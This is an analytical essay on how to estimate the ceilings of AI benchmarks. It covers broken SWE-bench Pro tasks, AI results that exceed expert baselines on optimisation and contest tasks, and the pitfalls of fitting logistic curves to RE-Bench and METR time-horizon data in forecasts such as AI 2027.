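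OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. If models could not pass any broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%.

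This is partly because some faults make a task easier. When a test checks too little of the requested feature, an incomplete fix can pass. The first review counted about 30 such tasks and the engineers counted about 69. Even if the best model had solved all of these and every sound task, it would have passed only 561 tasks by the first count or 551 by the second. It passed about 587. The remaining 26 to 36 must have come from tasks with other faults, perhaps because the model guessed an unstated requirement or had seen the original fix. A forecaster who took 70% as the ceiling would have set it 10 points below a score a model had already reached.

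## How far AI systems have gone past expert results

When an AI system beats every human at an open-ended task, the upper limit on performance must be at least the AI's score. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is possible. But its value to a forecaster depends on how strong the human result is, because a day's work by one good engineer is much easier to beat than the best solution many people could find in a year.

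### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest measured lead comes from a test that the AI company Anthropic runs on every model it releases, described in its *When AI builds itself*. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times over the starting code. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

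Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup is 13 times the human's 4-fold speedup, but this ratio doesn't compare it with the best a person could do, because the human figure is the time it takes to reach a modest speedup. Someone who reached 4-fold in a day could keep working. A 4-fold speedup is two doublings and a 52-fold speedup is 5.7, so at the same pace of one doubling every two to four hours, the researcher would reach 52-fold after 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are presumably harder to find, so it might take weeks, or the researcher might never get there. Anthropic gives no figure for a longer human attempt.

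The 31-fold speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that people can make gains of this size if enough of them keep trying. But that took many contestants almost two years, and the two tasks have different rules and starting code, so 31 and 52 are not directly comparable.

Anthropic also warns against relying on the figure of 52, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic considers the comparison with earlier models and the human more informative, since they all do the same task.

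That comparison can be converted to the RE-Bench forecast's scale by assuming that the raw score is the logarithm of running time. If the human's 4-fold speedup is as good as a reference solution, which scores 1, then a 52-fold speedup scores log 52 ÷ log 4, about 2.85. If the human's speedup is instead equivalent to the median RE-Bench baseliner's result after eight hours, which scores 0.66, the 52-fold speedup scores 0.66 × 2.85, about 1.9. The forecasters centred their estimate of the ceiling on 2.0, so on this task an AI would already be close to that ceiling or well past it. One task isn't enough to determine the ceiling for an average over five tasks, but this result suggests that 2.0 may be too low for tasks about speed.

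The result itself warrants caution because Anthropic tested its own models and doesn't explain how it arrived at the human figure or how many people attempted the task.

A second comparison from the company involves more research and less engineering. AI agents and two human researchers worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). The researchers recovered about 23% in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

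If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours. Even so, the result shows the humans had stopped far below what was possible on this test. It is weaker evidence about the underlying problem, because the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. An AI can score within 3 points of a test's ceiling while most of the real problem remains unsolved.

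### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic also has results from a test it uses to hire performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips. Hume, who designed the test, explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that candidates get a working but slow program for a simulated chip and try to reduce the number of clock cycles it needs. They may use AI tools. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024.

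Candidates originally had four hours. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 wrote a faster program than almost all of them had managed in that time. Hume then designed a new version that started from the point where the model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, working largely alone, matched the best human result on the new version within the two hours. The engineer who achieved that result had made heavy use of Claude 4, an older model.

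The model needed a hint, however. It passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most human candidates do, that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a trick that avoids the bottleneck. Both the model and most of the candidates had therefore underestimated what was achievable.

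Hume underestimated what was possible as well. While designing a replacement test, he used a problem he had solved at work by rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 rearranged the whole calculation instead, an approach that hadn't occurred to him. It wouldn't have worked in the real case, but it was a valid solution to the problem he had set.

Opus 4.5 also improved with more time. The table combines Hume's figures with later runs listed in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a public leaderboard for the test.

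| Who | Time | Clock cycles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human within the limit, with help from Claude 4 | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with improved software around it | Many hours | 1,363 |
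| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |
| Best human without a time limit | Unlimited | Unpublished, but below 1,363 |

As of January 2026, the fastest human solution, written with unlimited time, was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, according to Hume. Anthropic (2026) released the test to the public but did not disclose its cycle count for that solution, so we can't tell whether Claude Fable 5 has since beaten it.

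A score of 999 shows that the best two-hour human program took at least 1.8 times as many cycles as necessary. The leaderboard's organisers treat the AI scores as rough guides because each comes from a single run that others may not be able to repeat. But they check human entries on nine random inputs, count the worst result, and reject programs that exploit the scoring software.

The hiring test also shows why a speedup means little without its starting point. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the starting program takes 147,734 cycles in the public release but took 18,532 in the two-hour version. A program that takes 1,790 cycles is therefore 82.5 times as fast as the first and about 10 times as fast as the second. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup on the training code could have been lower by a similar factor if the company had started from better code.

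### Contests without a perfect score

The Japanese contest organiser AtCoder holds heuristic contests, in which programmers look for good approximate solutions to problems such as planning routes or schedules. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* explains that no computer could find the best possible solutions to these problems in a practical amount of time. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so even a winner can't be sure how much their score could be improved.

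AtCoder's 2025 world final gave 12 top-ranked humans and an OpenAI system ten hours to work on one problem. The system led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the system, a lead of about 9.5%.

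The AI scored lower than Psyho, the best human, in that final, so we can't use its score to estimate how far human performance can be exceeded. Psyho probably could have scored higher, since he had slept only about ten hours in three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*.

ALE-Agent, an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won a regular AtCoder contest in December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 humans. Contestants had four hours to plan production in a factory where machines build other machines. ALE-Agent's computing power cost about $1,300. Its method, which the problem's designers hadn't expected, valued machines that weren't running yet as though they already were.

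ALE-Agent's win was well above its usual level. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the system had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and that its overall rating corresponded to 66th place among active users. The win still proves that such a score is possible, but a forecaster judging whether AI has passed the top human should use the system's average, as they would for a person.

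OpenAI's system won the 2026 world final in July much more clearly. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) set one problem over two days, with no submissions overnight. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem they thought would suit humans. Psyho guessed, very roughly, that people would have needed at least several more days to catch up.

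If his guess is about right, the best humans would need perhaps two or three times the length of the contest to match the AI. They were still some way below the ceiling after two days, but the AI hadn't reached a level beyond human ability, so its advantage may have been mostly speed.

### Contests with a perfect score

In other contests, each problem has an exact solution, and a program either passes the judges' tests or fails. The ICPC World Finals, the main contest for university teams, had 12 such problems in 2025. St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11, and the next two teams solved 10 each (final scoreboard, ICPC 2025).

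OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run their code but had no internet access.

The 2026 AtCoder final also included a seven-hour exact-solution contest. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. There were two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The system took about three hours to solve one of the two hardest problems and solved the other later.

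The AI solved every problem at the ICPC, so we can't tell from its score how much better it was than the best team.

These contests also provide limited evidence about the ceiling on AI performance, because organisers generally need a correct solution to judge entries and so choose problems that someone has already solved. People could therefore reach the highest score given enough time. When an AI solves every problem and the best people don't, the result shows that the AI can find the solutions faster, but not whether it can find solutions that people never would.

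The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, is slightly more informative because nobody reached the maximum score of 600. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports 535.4 points for a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models and 498.27 for the best human, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access. The best student was about 102 points short of the maximum, and the AI system closed about 37 points of that gap. But the gap comes from a school contest with a known maximum, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how far AI could surpass professional engineers.

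### The smallest ceiling each result allows

When the AI's result is better than the human's, the gap between them is the least room that exists above that human result.

| Task | Human time | Best human | Best AI | Who measured it | Least room above the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 4–8 hours | 4 times faster | 52 times faster | Anthropic | A factor of 13 |
| Supervising a stronger model | About a week | 23% | 97% | Anthropic | 74 points |
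| Hiring test | 2 hours | About 1,790 cycles | 999 cycles | Hume and Paradigm | A factor of 1.8 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 2 days | Second to the AI | First | AtCoder | Some, but hard to quantify |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points | 1.65 trillion points | AtCoder | None shown |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 5 hours | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | ICPC for the teams | One problem, then the test ran out |

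The training-code result is the best evidence of a high ceiling. After a researcher had made the code 4 times as fast, it could still be sped up by at least another factor of 13. The hiring test gives a much smaller factor, partly because it compares AI with the best of many candidates instead of a typical skilled person, and partly because that candidate had AI help.

None of these results gives an upper limit. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup may be close to the best possible, or a later model may reach 200-fold. To know, we would need something like the hardware limits Nvidia calculated for its GPU benchmark, and those are hard to work out when a program can skip much of the calculation.

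### Skilled people with tools

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI can seldom do much better than skilled people who have good tools. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors because of accumulated knowledge and technology, with little change in their brains. AI adds to those tools, so it should be compared with a person who uses AI, whose performance also improves as the tools do.

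Narayanan and Kapoor think that games such as chess give a misleading idea of how far machines can surpass people. Chess has no hidden information or chance, and a computer can examine far more moves than a person can. Many real tasks involve unavoidable errors. A close election may be decided by an event that hasn't happened yet, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong, and a good human forecaster may already be nearly as accurate as possible. They therefore predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, particularly when the people work in teams.

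A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, claims that events have already falsified those two predictions or soon will. Even if the predictions turn out to be right, it wouldn't follow that engineers are also close to their limits.

The hiring test comes closest to the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. The best two-hour candidate was a strong engineer with an AI assistant, and Opus 4.5 first matched that result and then beat it. Hume considered asking candidates to do substantially better than Claude working alone, but he worried that they would always be behind. People usually spend half the time understanding the problem, and by then the model is further along, so a candidate's best strategy might be to watch it work.

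Their argument is stronger when people have more time. The fastest human solution to the hiring test was still ahead in January 2026. Recursive's AI system cut the NanoGPT record by only 3% after many contestants had worked on it for two years with modern tools. Neither case is decisive, since newer models may have beaten the hiring-test record and the NanoGPT record may be close to its limit. But researchers in the cases above never gave a leading expert both several weeks and the use of the AI model that the expert had to beat. Without such a test, an AI system's large lead over a person working for a day could be mostly due to speed.

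For the RE-Bench forecast, the comparison over the shorter time matters more, because the forecast's top-human score of 1.5 is for people with eight hours per task. That comparison gives fairly strong evidence that scores can go much higher than the human result. The evidence is much weaker on how far AI could get ahead of an entire field that also uses AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples leave out engineering work in which a computer can check each attempt quickly and chance plays little part, such as speeding up training code, writing programs for graphics chips and planning factory production. There are far more possible programs than people could try, and an AI can test one after another without getting tired. In these respects the work is closer to chess than to predicting elections, and it's where AI systems have their clearest leads.

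The measured cases leave out much of what engineers do. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He says this work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background knowledge. Nobody has a score for the best possible system design, or for how far a very good engineer's design falls short of it.

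How well a model does against experts also depends on how familiar the task is. For the latest hiring test, Hume used puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set so that a model couldn't rely on solutions from its training. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried, and his colleagues could still outperform it on the others. This shows a weakness of one model in one period, and Hume wonders how long the new test will last.

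Anthropic has roughly measured how much room there is to improve on good human judgement. It asked models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Good decisions may therefore be harder to improve on than training code, although comparing two next steps doesn't measure how much better an entire project might have gone.

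## Why past scores cannot reveal the ceiling

AI results above the human level give only a minimum for the ceiling. For most benchmarks, forecasters can't reliably estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to past scores and finding where it flattens, because early scores look almost the same whether the ceiling is high or low.

### The logistic curve

The usual choice is the logistic curve,

s(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))),

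where s(t) is the score at time t. L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never quite reaches. The steepness k sets how fast the curve climbs from near zero to near L. The midpoint t0 is the date at which the score is exactly half of L. Until then, each month's gain is larger than the one before, and afterwards each is smaller.

Long before the midpoint, exp(−k(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 hardly changes the result. What remains is

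s(t) ≈ L exp(−k t0) × exp(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth. L and t0 appear only in the product L exp(−k t0), so early scores can fix that product but not L itself. If the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves later by (ln 2)/k, the product stays the same.

Early scores depend on the ceiling only in how far they fall below the exponential. As a fraction of the exponential, this shortfall is s/L, so a score at 5% of the ceiling is 5% below the exponential, and a score at half the ceiling is 50% below it. Ordinary noise easily hides a shortfall of a few percent, and a small change in the growth rate k can hide a much larger one.

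The table shows five invented scores and two curves that fit them. The first curve has a ceiling of 1.2, a steepness of 0.10 per month and a midpoint in month 31. The second has a ceiling of 2.4, a steepness of 0.09 and a midpoint in month 42.

| Month | Invented score | Curve with ceiling 1.2 | Curve with ceiling 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
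| 18 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 36 | Not yet known | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 48 | Not yet known | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 60 | Not yet known | 1.14 | 2.00 |

Both curves are within 0.01 of every known score, although the last score is already a third of the lower ceiling. The score reaches 1.5 at about month 48 on one curve and never on the other. Another year of scores would probably show which curve fits better, since the two are 0.13 apart by month 36.

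### How large the error is

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how uncertain the ceiling is by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling is below 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives almost the same figure with 95% confidence.

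The error grows quickly when less of the curve is visible. Suppose someone records scores at regular intervals, starting at about 1% of the ceiling, with random errors of 10%, and estimates L, k and t0 together. By the standard formula for errors in a fit, the uncertainty about the ceiling is nearly three times as large when the last score is a quarter of the ceiling as when it is half, and about ten times as large when the last score is an eighth.

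If the error in the estimated ceiling is 20% at the halfway point, someone who has seen only a quarter of the curve knows the ceiling to within a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. For someone who has seen an eighth of the curve, the factor is roughly 6. These approximations show why a few more early scores don't help much.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low, according to Modis, who had fitted S-curves almost daily for 22 years. He says every fitting program has this bias and that noise makes it worse. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights on the points and keeps the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He called this bad luck and noted that it was within the expected error.

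A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve will predict future data well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) notes that S-curves often fit the past impressively, but argues that they usually predict the future less well than that fit suggests.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides an example. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a more flexible version of the logistic curve to case counts. It estimated that the United States would have 1,760,569 cases in total and that the curve would be almost flat by mid-July 2020. The country eventually recorded more than 100 million cases. Most of the error came from later waves, which no fit to the first wave could have included. The paper itself warns that predictions from early data are often futile and misleading.

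Modis describes the same pattern in technology, where a new S-curve often begins as the last one levels off. The L in a fitted curve is therefore the level at which the current trend would flatten. It can be far below the best possible result if current methods are near their limit and new ones are about to replace them.

### The dispute over RE-Bench

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed the ceiling in their RE-Bench forecast and fitted only the curve's other two parameters to past scores. When titotal fitted all three, the curve levelled off at about 0.5, which would mean that AI systems had almost reached their maximum by early 2025.

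titotal didn't believe this result. The point was that nobody can locate the ceiling of a logistic curve precisely until the data are clearly past the midpoint. The latest score was low enough to suggest a plateau, but titotal thought one such point was too little evidence. Given the bias that Modis describes, a low answer is what we should expect from a free fit to a few noisy scores.

The forecasters replied that a curve with a maximum of 0.5 deserves no weight, because the reference solutions already score 1.0 and there is reason to think much higher scores are possible. They accepted that their ceiling was a guess, or "estimate", but thought that fitting a curve with an estimated ceiling was better than fitting none. Their longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, adds that the estimate drew on METR's figures and human baseliners' scores. It defends using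 judgement to choose such values, although the forecasters dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

The ceiling cannot be below 1.0, because a reference solution has already reached that score. A fitting program that uses only AI scores does not account for this. A ceiling only just above 1.0 is also unlikely, since about one in ten human runs scored above 1.22.

But titotal is right that the AI scores don't support 2.0 over, say, 1.4. If the ceiling is 2.0, scores of about 0.5 are only a quarter of the way up the curve, and by the calculation above, the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.7 in either direction even with fairly accurate data. The forecasters used a much narrower range, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, so they must have got that precision from their judgement about the tasks.

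The fit is better than no fit if it is read as conditional on the assumed ceiling. With L set to 2.0, the scores can give reasonable values for k and t0, and therefore a date that holds if the ceiling really is 2.0. Giving separate dates for several ceilings, including one too low for the score to reach 1.5, would have been clearer.

### An S-curve through METR's time horizons

Time horizons have no fixed top score, but researchers can still fit an S-curve to them and look for signs of slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), using METR's 50% horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The midpoint of their curve was 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they published in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had fitted an S-curve to earlier METR data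 and put the midpoint far in the future.

The result depends heavily on how one measures the error of a fit. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves. Missing a 200-minute horizon by 10% adds 20² = 400 to the total error, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, adds only about 16. Their curve therefore mainly reflects the last few models, whose horizons rose roughly in a straight line.

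METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, as does Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*. On that scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a 10% error counts the same for a 2019 model as for a 2025 model.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes per horizon, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (the square roots of their mean squared errors, 27 and 340). They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR didn't choose its curve to minimise that error. They also tested both curves only on data used to fit them.

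A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint, so we can estimate the plateau from the midpoint. In METR's figures from January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, has one of 214 minutes. A curve between them would be at about 130 to 155 minutes at the midpoint in early June, which implies a plateau of roughly four and a half to five hours. The plateau would be lower on the older METR figures that Ge and colleagues used, because these models had shorter horizons in them.

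METR's later measurements are well above that. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. In 2025, titotal also drew an S-curve through METR's 80% horizons, with an arbitrary plateau at 10 hours, to show that many different futures fit the same points. The 12- and 16-hour figures don't test that curve because they are 50% horizons, which are longer than 80% horizons.

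The single S-curve was therefore wrong about where growth would stop, but Ge and colleagues rely more on a second model. In it, a horizon is the product of a base-model factor and a reasoning factor, where reasoning means training that teaches a model to work through problems step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with an estimated midpoint of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

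They also prove more generally that if several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product keeps growing until the last midpoint and then levels off. Its percentage growth rate drops a little each time one of the curves flattens, but over a few years the growth can look exponential. Years of rapid progress could therefore give way to a plateau soon if reasoning is the last big advance, or continue if another arrives in time. Ge and colleagues accept that the data can't show which will happen, and that judging this requires knowledge of the field.

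METR's measurements are a weaker test of the second model because they become unreliable where it predicts flattening. Still, actual growth was faster than the model predicted. At the pace of METR's original trend, doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 10.6 hours by July 2026. Mythos Preview had passed that by May.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data up to Mythos and still see exponential growth. But they find that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI systems made most of the harder increase in 2025, and horizon growth did not slow down, which if anything counts against the midpoint that Ge and colleagues found for that year.

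Ge and colleagues said from the start that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them with a rigorous forecast. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats this and calls for stricter ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Their first curve failed, which supports that call just as much as a failed exponential would have.

### When scores do constrain the ceiling

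Scores become informative about the ceiling once growth has clearly slowed. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − s/L), where k is the initial rate, s is the score and L is the ceiling, so it falls in a straight line as the score rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose a score grew by 10% a month at first and grows by 4% a month now that it has reached 0.9. Then 1 − 0.9/L = 0.4, which gives a ceiling of 1.5. If the current rate is really 3%, the ceiling is about 1.3, and if it is 5%, the ceiling is 1.8.

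The same calculation is nearly useless early on. If the true ceiling is 1.5, a score of 0.15 should be growing by 9% a month. An error of half a percentage point in measuring that growth would change the estimated ceiling to 1.0 if the measurement were too low, or 3.0 if it were too high.

Slowing scores are evidence of a ceiling only if the task causes the slowdown, rather than a change in who is trying or how hard. A forecaster who fitted a curve during the half-year pause in the NanoGPT speedrun would have found a convincing plateau in the wrong place. Modis similarly requires, for all S-curve forecasts, that the future contain the same kinds of events as the past. New products don't break this condition if such products kept arriving during the period the data covers, but an advance unlike anything in that period does.

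Anyone fitting a logistic curve should also have some reason to expect that shape. Modis looks for something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, as a species does, or for data that already follow a large part of the curve. AI benchmark scores don't obviously measure anything that grows this way, and in the early years they cover too little of the curve.

Information from outside the scores, such as a hardware limit or a human record, can fix L or narrow its range. The forecaster then needs the scores mainly to estimate k and t0.

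## How the assumed ceiling moves the forecast date

After choosing a ceiling and estimating the steepness of the logistic curve, a forecaster calculates how long the curve takes to rise from the current score to the saturation threshold.

### From a ceiling to a date

For a logistic curve with ceiling L, steepness k and midpoint t0, the ratio of the score to the distance still left below the ceiling is

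s / (L − s) = exp(k(t − t0)).

The logarithm of this ratio therefore rises by k every year. To find the time T from a present score s0 to a threshold S, we take the difference between the two logarithms and divide it by k:

T = (1/k) [ln(S / (L − S)) − ln(s0 / (L − s0))].

On RE-Bench, the best AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6, and the threshold is 1.5. Suppose k is 1 a year. With a ceiling of 2.0, the first logarithm is ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.10, and the second is ln(0.6/1.4), or −0.85, so the wait is 1.95 years and saturation comes around the end of 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic got "sometime in 2026" from their fitted curve, so a k of 1 is about right or slightly low.

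| Assumed ceiling | Room above the threshold | Years from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.44 |
| 1.67 | 0.17 | 2.76 |
| 1.55 | 0.05 | 3.86 |
| 1.5 or lower | None | Never |

Lowering the ceiling adds much more time than raising it saves. With no ceiling, growth would be exponential and the wait would still be ln(1.5/0.6), or 0.92 years. Lowering the ceiling toward the threshold of 1.5 can lengthen the wait without limit. When the ceiling is just above the threshold, halving the gap between them adds about eight months, and a curve with a ceiling of exactly 1.5 approaches 1.5 but never reaches it.

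Holding k fixed is a simplification, because a forecaster who changes the ceiling would normally fit the curve again. Suppose the score had been 0.2 a year before it reached 0.6. A curve through both points has a k of 1.32 if the ceiling is 2.25 and 1.45 if it is 1.55. The higher k offsets some of the delay caused by the lower ceiling, so the wait with a ceiling of 1.55 is 2.1 times the wait with 2.25, instead of 2.3 times with k fixed. Refitting makes no difference when the ceiling is at or below the threshold.

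The threshold, which is the best human's average score on RE-Bench, affects the forecast date at least as much as the ceiling does. Its plausible range is about 1.1 to 1.9. With the ceiling at 2.0 and k at 1, an AI would match a human average of 1.1 after 1.0 years and one of 1.9 after 3.8 years. These dates are further apart than the dates for ceilings of 2.25 and 1.55, so spending money on testing more top engineers might improve the forecast more than spending it on refining the ceiling.

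### The half-year claim

Lifland and Jurkovic say that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year, and they conclude that the choice has little effect. The table supports this for ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25. Lowering the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.75 moves the date 0.50 years later, and raising it to 2.25 moves the date 0.24 years earlier. The shift depends on k, so at half the pace the same changes would move the date twice as far.

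For comparison, Lifland's May 2025 revision of the whole forecast made a better allowance for diminishing returns in software research, and that change alone moved his median date for a superhuman coder by eight months. An error of 0.25 in the ceiling moves the date by less than that, provided the ceiling stays well above 1.5.

titotal objected to that condition. The forecasters tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all of them well above their own estimate of the best human, so the date was bound to look stable. With a ceiling of 1.4, saturation would never come. The next step of 0.25 below the tested range, from 1.75 to 1.5, is already enough to turn a wait of two and a half years into an endless one.

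Some human runs scored above 1.5, but this doesn't prove that an average of 1.5 is possible or rule out a ceiling as low as 1.4, because the highest achievable score varies widely by task. Epoch AI lists estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks of 1.25, 1.36, 1.48, 1.80, 1.81, 2.51 and 2.53. By these estimates, nobody can reach 1.5 on three of the tasks, so a system would have to make up the difference on the other four to average 1.5.

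The seven estimated maximums average 1.82. A ceiling of 1.4 looks unlikely, because the estimates would have to be too high by an average of 0.42, and such estimates seem more likely to be too low. A ceiling of 1.55 or 1.6 is more plausible, and 1.55 would delay saturation by almost two years compared with 2.0. The forecast also counts a score only if the AI costs no more per task than a human, which could keep the scores that count some way below the highest possible ones.

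So the half-year figure correctly describes the cases the forecasters tried, but it is poor support for the broader claim that the ceiling hardly matters.

### Cases that never reach the threshold

The forecasters drew ceilings from a bell curve. Each ceiling above 1.5 gives its own forecast date, and a ceiling of 1.5 or lower gives none. The share of draws that give no date depends on whether the curve is centred on 2.0, as theirs was, or on 1.67, the average of METR's estimates.

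The survey that Lifland helped write for AI Digest suggests that the higher figure is an estimate of the maximum with no time limit. The survey puts that maximum at around 2.0, and treats METR's task-by-task ceilings, which average about 1.5 to 1.8, as what a person could reach in a week. This makes 2.0 more reasonable than it looks in the forecast, because an AI may be able to fit far more than a human week of work into the 16 hours per task that the forecast allows, though it might not achieve everything that unlimited time would allow.

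The next table keeps the forecasters' standard deviation of 0.25 and uses four different means, again with a k of 1.

| Mean of the ceiling range | Cases that never reach 1.5 | Median wait | Wait until 80% of cases have reached 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 1.95 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.82 | 10% | 2.25 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.67 | 25% | 2.76 years | Never |
| 1.55 | 42% | 3.86 years | Never |

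The median is the wait that half of the cases exceed. A case that succeeds after five years and a case that never succeeds both count as longer than the median, so replacing one with the other doesn't change it. The median therefore stays finite as long as fewer than half of the cases fail. In the last row, someone who read only "median 3.9 years" would not know that 42% of the cases never succeed.

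A single endless case makes the average wait infinite, so the average exposes the problem but is useless as a summary. A forecaster might drop the endless cases and summarise the rest, but this makes the forecast look more optimistic than it is. With a mean ceiling of 1.67, dropping them cuts the median wait from 2.76 years to 2.45 and leaves out the quarter of cases that most deserve attention.

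A forecast should give the share of cases in which AI never crosses the threshold, alongside a median that counts those cases as later than any date. The chance of crossing by a few specific years is also useful, because it stays meaningful however many cases never cross. Lifland and Jurkovic do something like this for the superhuman coder, where several of their ranges end in ">2050", but this doesn't show whether the late cases cross in 2055 or never.

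### The dates the simulation used

For the final simulation, the forecasters entered their own date ranges for saturation instead of using the date from the fitted curve. Each range is an 80% interval, leaving a 10% chance that saturation comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later.

| Source of the date | Start of the range | End of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, as titotal reads the graph | Early 2026 | Early 2027 |
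| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 | January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 | November 2026 |

titotal found this by reading the code, which contains no function that uses the RE-Bench scores, and complained that the forecasters had done the calculation and then thrown it away. Both entered ranges peak about half a year earlier than the curve's dates, although Lifland's median is later. titotal at first accused the write-up of leaving the ranges out, then found them in a table, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood", but still held that a reader would think the curve's output fed into the model. It was certainly easy to miss. *The practical value of flawed models*, by someone who had experimented with the simulation code, lists the unused curve among the problems that only titotal's post brought to light.

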